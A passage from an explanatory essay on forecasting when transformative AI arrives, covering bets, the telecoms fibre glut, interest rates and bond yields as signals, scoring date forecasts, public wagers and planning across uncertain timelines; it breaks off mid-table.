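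An investor who stakes 20% comes out ahead only if the first win comes within four years, and the chance of that is 48%. With the Kelly stake, the first win can come as late as the seventh year, which raises the chance to 68%. The *average* wealth of people who stake 20% still grows by 4% a year, but only because a few win several times and become very rich.

The Kelly stake also depends on the investor knowing the odds. At a payout of eight times the stake, the bet breaks even when the yearly chance is 12.5%. A constant chance of 15% a year means an average wait of 6.7 years, and 12.5% means eight years. An investor who assumes 15% when the true chance is 12.5% has an average date 16 months too early, has no advantage, and should bet nothing. Betting half the Kelly stake, a common precaution, keeps about three quarters of the growth in this example and loses less if the odds are worse than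 the investor thinks.

### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies and their investors were right that internet traffic was growing exponentially, but many of them thought it was doubling much faster than it was. The usual claim was that traffic doubled every three months or 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, looked for the data behind this claim. In *Internet growth*, he found that traffic was growing by about 100% a year, so it was doubling once a year instead of three or four times.

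The formula for the crossing date shows how much this matters. The table compares the two growth rates for a company that builds a network for the traffic it expects in one, two or three years.

| Years ahead | Growth at one doubling per 100 days | Growth at one doubling per year | Years until actual traffic fills the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 2-fold | 3.7 |
| 2 | 160-fold | 4-fold | 7.3 |
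| 3 | 2,000-fold | 8-fold | 11 |

A network built for three years of predicted growth would be about 250 times too large after those three years, and traffic would take another eight years to fill it.

In a 2010 post to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko traced the claim to an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper. The paper attributed the estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days to UUNET, one of the largest internet backbone companies. In another post, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing real growth in the capacity of their own network, not traffic or the internet as a whole.

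Better data might have corrected the mistake, but network companies wouldn't release their traffic figures. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, the true growth rate took five years to come out. CAIDA thought traffic might have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996, then every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. It also found that simple arithmetic could have shown that the claim was false. Six years of doubling every 90 days would multiply traffic 16 million times, far more than people online could have produced when most of them used slow modems.

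More than a dozen companies relied on the claim when they built expensive networks, according to Neowin's *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, a repost of an MSNBC story. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* concluded that there was a glut of optical fibre that would take a long time to absorb, even though traffic was growing vigorously. Other bottlenecks, such as the "last mile" of cable that connects each home to the network, would matter more than long-distance capacity.

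Excess capacity can ruin companies while their traffic grows. When several half-empty networks compete for customers, each can cut its prices almost to the cost of running the lines, which leaves little to repay the money borrowed to build them. If traffic doubles in a year and the price per unit of traffic halves, revenue doesn't grow. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, followed in July, although its collapse also involved a huge accounting fraud.

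In his slides *Internet traffic growth*, Odlyzko quotes an industry saying, "If you build it, they will come", and answers the question of how quickly with "Not as quickly as many hope." AI investors have better public data than telecoms investors did, because METR and Epoch AI publish their measurements. But those measurements track what AI models can do, whereas the return on a data centre depends on how much customers pay to use the models.

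### What interest rates could say about the date

If many investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, market prices should reflect that. Share prices are hard to interpret because they also depend on which companies succeed and how much profit they make. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead.

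They argue that real rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have none. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form, the relationship is

**r = ρ + g/σ**

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The discount rate ρ reflects how much people prefer the present to the future, and it rises with the risk of death. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. The 30% annual growth that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI without a catastrophe gives a rate of 31%.

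This version assumes that everyone knows the future growth rate. Uncertainty makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate:

r = ρ + g/σ − variance of growth/(2σ²)

For example, a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% raises expected growth by 2.8 percentage points. If σ is 1, the extra uncertainty lowers the interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. Uncertainty would have to be much larger to cancel the effect of higher expected growth.

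Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a blog post, where they calculated how much different arrival dates for transformative AI should add to the interest rate on a 30-year loan. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI causes human extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
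| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year US real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The model gives 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI, so it somewhat overestimates rates in general. But real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data the three economists used, and they concluded that markets were putting very little probability on transformative AI within ten years.

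Past data gives the theory some support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. There is also evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened life expectancy. None of this evidence includes growth near 30% a year, so applying it to transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

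### Why rates are a poor guide to dates

Ordinary economic events can move interest rates as much as a large change in expected AI dates. The 30-year US real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022. In the table, a two-point increase corresponds to raising the chance of transformative AI by 2043 from zero to about a third. Chow and colleagues thought high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were more likely causes than expectations about AI. An investor who looked only at the interest rate couldn't have told these explanations apart.

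The predicted rise in interest rates also depends on what kind of growth AI brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues accept that faster growth might not raise rates if AI kept creating new goods that people badly wanted, because people who were already rich would still value extra money. Rates might also not rise if people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's.

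AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This can happen if shareholders capture the gains while the people whose savings determine the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Chow and colleagues argue in their blog post that inequality would weaken the rise in rates but not remove it, because wealthy people have the most influence on prices and would want to spend more now. The two models predict opposite changes in rates, so a low interest rate doesn't show whether investors expect AGI soon.

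### Bond yields around model releases

Another way to study investors' beliefs is to see how prices change when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it matures, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises.

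Yields on long-term bonds fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before many of the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and measured how yields changed around them. For bonds of five years and longer, random dates produced changes this large within 15 trading days either side about 4% of the time (p = 0.039, after correcting for the number of different bonds tested). With 30 trading days either side, the p-value was 0.13, which is not statistically significant. A second test, which shifts the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time, gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.15. The evidence that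 yields fell is therefore reasonably good over a few weeks and much weaker over longer periods.

The researchers also divided the releases by whether the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier around them, as it did for 17, or later, as it did for the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news about the speed of AI progress. If bad news had the opposite effect, yields should have risen around the other 13, but they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases may have been mildly good news, because forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, tended to improve.

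If faster progress had made investors expect transformative AI sooner, yields should have risen, according to the theory of Chow and colleagues. They fell instead. Under a similar model, this implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. It would be odd, though not impossible, for good news about AI to make investors expect slower growth.

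Bond yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth. AI might shift wealth towards people who save much of their income, and they may buy more bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe related work in which good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer and lets it borrow at lower rates.

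The kind of release seems to matter as well. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares models that companies keep private with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found that yields fell around the private releases and rose around the open ones. This would be hard to explain if yields depended only on when investors expected advanced AI to arrive.

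Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but say their data can't show which explanation for the fall in yields is right. Without knowing that, nobody can use the size of the fall to work out when transformative AI will arrive.

### Betting on interest rates

Chow and colleagues suggested that people who expect transformative AI soon should bet on rising interest rates, most simply by shorting government bonds. They mention in their blog post that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he had shorted 30-year bonds.

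For each percentage point that yields rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration in years. One fund of long-term inflation-linked US bonds had a duration of about 20 years, so a three-point rise would cut its price by around 60%, and anyone who had shorted it would profit. But if yields fall by 0.1 points around a typical model release, the same short position loses about 2%. An investor who shorted bonds to bet on rapid AI progress could therefore lose money because that progress arrived. In 2022, long-term rates rose by two points, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, which would have earned the short seller roughly 40%.

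Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market could first move the wrong way and force an investor to give up the position. An investor who correctly expects a sudden catastrophe would also have no time to collect the winnings.

These risks also weaken the argument that interest rates can be used to forecast when AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues estimate that at least $1 trillion would be at stake in the US government bond market alone if long-term rates were three percentage points too low, and they doubt that professional investors would pass up so much money. But an investor can profit only by holding a short position in bonds until other investors change their minds. That could happen long before transformative AI exists, so the investor may not have to wait for the technology itself. It could also take longer than the investor's lenders and clients will tolerate.

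## How should an uncertain date be stated, scored and revised?

A forecaster can state a milestone's uncertain arrival date as a date distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible date. Journalists, investors and officials usually want a single year instead. Forecasters can reduce a distribution to one year in several ways, and the results can be years apart.

### What a single year leaves out

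In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with a forecast Kokotajlo made in early 2026 for the arrival of AGI. AGI here means AI that can match the best human experts at almost any mental task.

| Summary | Definition | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | the single most likely year | 2028 |
| Median | the date by which the chance of arrival is 50% | 2030 |
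| 80% interval | the range that leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% | 2027 to after 2050 |

Although 2028 was the most likely year, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that this AI would arrive by then. The mode also depends on how finely we divide time. Ord splits the same forecast by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term is therefore the most likely, even though 2028 falls in the current one.

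The median is usually a better summary, but it doesn't show how wide the distribution is. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away when Ord wrote, and Ord expects almost everyone to hear "four years" as something like three to five. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. The average date is even less useful, because a small chance of a very late arrival can move the average by years, and the average is undefined if the milestone might never arrive.

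Ord says that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If nothing has happened by January 2029, a reader who remembers only "2028" will think Kokotajlo was wrong, although he gave that outcome a probability of more than 70%. Ord expects *AI 2027* to get this reaction next year, because many news outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

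A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the group's forecast had slipped from 2027 to 2031 and lost some trust in the group. Kokotajlo explained to another reader that both his and Lifland's medians were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project also complained that newspapers had attributed the wrong forecast to Kokotajlo. Its website showed results based on Lifland's estimates by default, which led to the mistake.

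The website's default date was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. It wasn't the median of anyone's distribution, and the two can be quite different. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Using the median for both gives 2030, but the chance of having both by then is only 25%, so the milestone's median date is later.

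Single dates can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Someone worried about AI may stress that it could transform the world within a few years, while someone more cautious says it will probably take longer. Both statements fit Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives a 28% chance by January 2029 and a 72% chance of later or never. Forecasters can avoid most of this confusion by stating the chance of arrival by several fixed dates. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance rises from 28% by January 2029 to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

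### Revising a forecast when nothing happens

If the current presidential term ends without the milestone, the 28% probability that Kokotajlo gave to that term has to move to later dates. Dividing each remaining probability by 0.72, their total, makes them add up to 100% again.

| Period | Early 2026 forecast | If nothing happens by January 2029 | If nothing happens by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
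| Until January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later or never | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If the first term passes without arrival, the chance of arrival during the next term rises from 35%, as estimated in 2026, to 49%. But the median date moves later, from 2030 to about the spring of 2033. In January 2029 the median wait would be a little over four years, nearly as long as it was three years earlier.

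No prediction failed when this forecast's median moved later, though a critic might say the forecast keeps receding. Kokotajlo could have calculated the later median in advance. A forecaster can expect a median to move later for as long as the milestone hasn't arrived, but shouldn't expect the probability of a specific claim to rise or fall. In early 2026 there was a 72% chance that the figure for the next term would rise to 49% and a 28% chance that it would fall to zero because the milestone had already arrived. The weighted average is 35%, the original forecast.

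Uncertainty can also grow as time passes. The AI Futures Project expects new data to narrow its forecasts on average, but says they could widen if progress looks slower than expected. Computing power and staff grow more slowly at later dates, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

If the milestone has not arrived by January 2029, that is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast. He gave a 28% chance of arrival by then. Suppose a sceptic gave 5%, and a reader initially found the two equally credible. The reader's confidence in Kokotajlo should then fall from 50% to 43%.

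The more confident a forecast is, the more credibility it should lose if it fails. In early 2025 Amodei wrote that his "country of geniuses" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If that means 95% and a sceptic gave a 10% chance of arrival by then, a reader who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should have only about 5% confidence in Amodei's if 2030 ends without the milestone arriving. By February 2026 Amodei was giving a 90% chance within ten years, a much weaker claim.

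### Revising a forecast when the pace changes

If a milestone has not happened yet, that rules out only the dates that have already passed. Evidence that progress is faster or slower than expected should shift the whole distribution earlier or later.

One way to revise a forecast date is to divide the time left until the milestone in a scenario by the pace of progress, as the AI Futures Project does for *AI 2027*. It uses this method only if events are roughly following the scenario, because there is no single pace to estimate if they have taken a different path altogether.

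Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead calculated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

The method assumes that the past pace will continue. By August 2026, 16 months after *AI 2027* came out, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace had covered 12 months of the scenario. A milestone that the scenario reaches after 21 months was then nine scenario months away. Reaching it would take 12 more months at the same pace, nine if progress sped up to match the scenario, and 18 if it slowed to half the scenario's pace.

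The same calculation can rescale a date distribution. If progress turns out to be twice as fast as a forecaster assumed, waits of one, four and 25 years become six months, two years and 12.5 years. But if the late dates represent the possibility that AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, faster progress on benchmarks shouldn't halve the wait for that idea.

#### The November 2026 revision

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before led to a much larger revision. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR estimated, it was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

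They used it to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI. In one method, they kept only the simulated futures from the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

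| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
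| Extending the productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |

Before the METR report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this milestone arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. All the authors now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

The February 2027 date is the least reliable in the table. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. The simulations that match it are therefore unusual and may have reached 1.7x for reasons that don't apply in reality. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later again. They tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

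The measurement could also be wrong. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were progressing. A forecaster who could have predicted roughly what METR would find should have revised the forecast before the report came out.

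### Scoring a distribution

A scoring rule scores a date distribution numerically, based on how much probability it gave to what happened. Calling the distribution "right" or "wrong" loses most of the information in it.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome:

**logarithmic score = ln(probability of the year in which the event happened)**

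A score of 0 is perfect, and more negative scores are worse. A forecaster who gave the actual year zero probability scores minus infinity.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also counts how far off the forecast was in time. At each date it compares the forecast chance that the event has happened by then, F(t), with a step function H(t), which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards:

**CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt**

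For dates, the CRPS is measured in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names one date with complete certainty, the score is the number of years the date is off.

For example, two forecasts might cover a milestone that will arrive between 2027 and 2036. The narrow one gives 20% to 2027, 50% to 2028, 23% to 2029 and 1% to each later year. The broad one gives 10% to every year. The table uses a yearly version of the CRPS, which adds up the squared differences at the end of each year.

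| Year of arrival | Log score, narrow | Log score, broad | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | −0.7 | −2.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 2030 | −4.6 | −2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2034 | −4.6 | −2.3 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The narrow forecast scores much better than the alternative if the milestone arrives in 2028, and worse if it arrives in 2030 or 2034. Its logarithmic score is the same for 2030 and 2034 because it gave each year a 1% probability. Its CRPS is much worse for 2034 because almost all of its probability was on dates at least five years too early. The CRPS therefore suits users whose losses grow with the error in the date, such as a company paying for unused computers.

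Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Widening a forecast to be safe, or narrowing it to sound confident, worsens the expected score.

#### Scoring before the event happens

A forecast can be scored each year before the milestone arrives, and the yearly scores add up to the final one. The narrow forecast gave a 7% probability that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2029, and the broad one gave 70%. If it hasn't arrived by then, their logarithmic scores so far are ln 0.07 = −2.7 and ln 0.7 = −0.4. If it then arrives in 2030, the narrow forecast's conditional probability for that year, 1/7, adds ln(1/7) = −1.9 and brings its total to −4.6, the same as in the table.

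Forecasters can also calculate the CRPS over only the dates that have passed. By the end of 2029, it would be 1.4 for the narrow forecast and 0.14 for the broad one.

These partial scores favour people who predict late dates. Someone who says the milestone will never arrive scores perfectly every year until it does, then gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Partial scores are most useful for identifying forecasters who were too confident in an early date, and can't yet identify those who were too confident in a late one.

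A forecast also needs a stated probability and a clear test before anyone can score it. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's confidence in its prediction for early 2027 is unclear, and that some of its statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%. If the most capable AI stays inside the company, outsiders might have to wait to judge whether the prediction came true.

### Public wagers

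Bets make forecasters commit to a deadline and a test. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges converse with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Under the bet's rules, each interview lasts two hours and the machine has to fool at least two of three judges. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity.

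At the end of 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from understanding a new film to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

Both deadlines are still ahead, one in 13 months and the other in three years. Under Marcus and Brundage's terms, AI that can do seven of the tasks in December 2027 counts the same as AI that can do none. Brundage will lose even if AI can do the eighth a month later, although he will have been nearly right about the technology. Kapor and Kurzweil's terms add another possible delay, because somebody has to organise the long interviews before a capable machine can pass them.

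A bet that an AI milestone will arrive by a deadline depends on when it arrives as well as whether it does. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast thinks the milestone will very probably arrive eventually, but sees a 72% chance of losing a bet that it will arrive by January 2029. That bet is worth taking only if a win pays more than about $2.60 in profit for every dollar staked. An even-money bet is worth taking only if the deadline is later than the forecast's median date.

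People who want to bet can still find it difficult to agree on terms. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed a bet based on someone's claim of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The proposed test was whether AI would replace half of all knowledge-work positions by 2030. The person challenged objected that this wasn't the original claim. The claim and a separate estimate of how long businesses would take to adopt AGI together implied only a 1 in 16 chance by 2030, or fair odds of 15 to 1. They also had to settle what counts as knowledge work and whether to include jobs that don't exist yet.

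One comment in that discussion joked that the $1,000 at stake might be nearly worthless by then. If AI changes the economy enough, money may no longer be useful to someone who wins a bet on it. One solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start and for the other person to repay a larger sum if the event hasn't happened by the deadline.

### Using several bets

Betting on several deadlines can show whether someone was wrong about the direction of AI or only about the timing. Suppose a believer who shares Kokotajlo's forecast buys three contracts from a sceptic. Each pays $100 if the milestone arrives by its deadline. The January 2029 contract costs $15, the January 2033 one $40 and the January 2037 one $50, for a total of $105. The table compares this with spending the same $105 on seven January 2029 contracts.

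| Arrival of the milestone | Believer's probability | Profit from three deadlines | Profit from one deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% | $195 | $595 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | $95 | −$105 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | −$5 | −$105 |
| Later or never | 24% | −$105 | −$105 |

With one deadline, the believer has a 72% chance of losing everything, and loses the same amount whether the milestone is a month late or never comes. With three deadlines, the believer still makes a profit if the milestone is up to four years late, and loses almost nothing if it is up to eight years late, but the expected profit falls from $91 to $62. With estimates of 5%, 15% and 25% for arrival by the three deadlines, the sceptic would also expect to profit from the three contracts.

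Bets on intermediate measurements can settle part of a disagreement sooner. The reader who complained about the four-year delay asked the AI Futures Project for bets by named forecasters on small, checkable milestones. They could bet on METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2027, for example. A bet that it will be longer than it was a year earlier tests only the direction of progress, while a bet that it will pass 16 hours also tests the pace.

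Such bets can't settle every disagreement about dates, because two people who disagree only about how much benchmarks matter would make the same bet on next year's time horizon. Other disagreements may show up in short-term forecasts. In the survey forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on FrontierMath than those who expected it later.

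They could instead bet on what AI will be able to do when it reaches a certain score, whenever that happens. For example, they could bet on whether a leading AI company will still employ human software engineers one year after METR measures an 80% horizon of one month. If reaching that horizon takes three years longer than expected, the bet starts three years later and neither side loses because of the delay. The knowledge-work wager could also be split into one bet on whether AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and another on how many years after AGI arrives half of those jobs are gone.

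## How should plans be made when the date may be years off?

Governments, research funders and AI companies have to prepare for advanced AI without knowing when it will arrive. Their preparations can take anywhere from months to a decade. An organisation that plans for a single date may finish too late if AI arrives sooner, or neglect slow projects it would have had time to complete if AI arrives later.

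### Planning for a range of dates

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that planners should take a broad range of arrival dates seriously. Well-informed people still disagree widely about the date, so anyone with a narrow range has to believe that most of the others are wrong. Many individual forecasters also have broad ranges, including Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early.

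Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Disagreement is a good reason to start with a broad forecast, but new evidence can shift it. METR's November findings at Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Planners who trust those findings should put more probability on early dates than they would have in March, although fast progress at one company doesn't rule out later dates.

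Ord warns against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, as a minister might after hearing that the date is uncertain. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the date becomes clear, when there may be time only for crude emergency measures.

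Ord recommends that people working on AI risk hold a portfolio of projects. The share that hedges against early arrival should be larger than the probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. The portfolio should also include slow projects, such as founding a research field or building a movement, which can achieve far more than quick ones if there is time. For example, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since.

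One of Ord's examples is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

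The answer depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was 2030, less than five years away, so by his forecast the book would keep less than half its value. But his milestone is AI that matches top human experts, and a book could still be useful for a while after that.

A slow project may also have to succeed in a very different world. Ord points out that by 2035 other politicians will probably be in power, new companies may lead the AI industry, and China may have built a strong chip industry. So he is less keen on approaches that depend on the details of today's world. A five-year project that relies on one minister's support could fail even if transformative AI is decades away.

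### Should most people still focus on early arrival?

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Ord that he agreed the range is broad but thought most people should focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thought each person can achieve more if arrival is early, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also argued that work aimed at early arrival would mostly stay useful if arrival were late, while work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if arrival were early.

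We can use a simple model to see how much of this disagreement comes from the probabilities. Suppose people divide their effort between preparing for arrival within five years and preparing for later arrival. Each doubling of either effort adds a fixed benefit, and neither kind of work helps in the other case. The best share of effort for early arrival is then

**early share = (p × k) ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)**

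Here p is the chance that the milestone arrives within five years, and doubling effort achieves k times as much if it arrives by then as if it arrives later.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Early share if k = 1 | If k = 2 | If k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 50% | 67% | 80% |

With Ord's probability, early work deserves half the effort only if it achieves four times as much as later work, while with Greenblatt's it deserves half even if it achieves no more. Their probabilities differ partly because they define the milestone differently, since AI would probably automate AI research before it transformed the world.

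Work aimed at early arrival deserves more effort if it also helps when arrival is late. Suppose that one person's work aimed at early arrival would achieve twice as much if arrival is early as their work aimed at late arrival would if arrival is late, and that the late-arrival work would achieve nothing if arrival is early. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, that person should choose the early-arrival work if it would achieve more than half as much as the late-arrival work when arrival is late.

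If AI arrives late, how much value early-focused work keeps depends on the kind of work. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees that switching from short plans to long ones is easier than the reverse, because late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. But he notes that some projects, such as building a community, take years no matter how many people join at the end. Early-focused work can also do harm. In an objection to Greenblatt, one reader argued that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building more advanced AI themselves, which speeds up progress.

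Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares how much good people could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover is 30–50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

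MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. They doubt that funders do, because new projects would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. Funders would also have more resources later. The effective altruism community, which supports work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make its resources two to six times as large. For work on improving the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor favour focusing on arrival dates more than ten years away. They call their methods rough, and the 30–50% rests on their own guesses about politics after AGI.

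Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. In Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, that is soon after January 2029. This rule could suit a single organisation, but if everyone used it, nobody would prepare for the other dates. Delaney thinks people should specialise even if they agree on the forecast, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates.

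Greenblatt's argument is convincing for people who can do useful research or policy work now, and METR's November findings strengthen it. It is less convincing for projects that need many consecutive years, because nobody can make up those years later. Even with a 50% chance of early arrival and a fourfold advantage for early work, the model above leaves a fifth of the effort for late arrival.

### When it pays to wait

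Ord's warning against waiting seems to conflict with a well-known result in economics, that companies should often delay an investment until they know more. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a government considering a canal through the Everglades, a wetland in Florida. The government can still build the canal next year if it waits, but it can't undo the damage once it builds. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin.

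This idea is the basis of real options theory, which treats an opportunity to invest like a call option on a share. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* applies the theory to companies' investment decisions in general.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, building now earns $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns an average of $386 in today's money, because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because it would lose more from a year without revenue than it would gain from knowing the price.

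McDonald and Siegel studied a project whose value changes randomly all the time. If the value has no upward or downward trend, the firm should invest once

**benefit ÷ cost ≥ ε ÷ (ε − 1)**, where ε is the solution above 1 of ½σ² × ε × (ε − 1) = r + λ

Here σ² is the yearly variance of the project's growth, r is the interest rate, and λ is the yearly chance that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless. With r at 2%, σ² at 0.02 and λ at zero, ε is 2, so the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also concludes that a ratio of two can be right for reasonable values.

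Preparing for AI resembles the case where λ is above zero, because the milestone's arrival ends the opportunity to prepare. The next table keeps r and σ² the same and changes only λ.

| Yearly chance that the opportunity ends | Benefit needed per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
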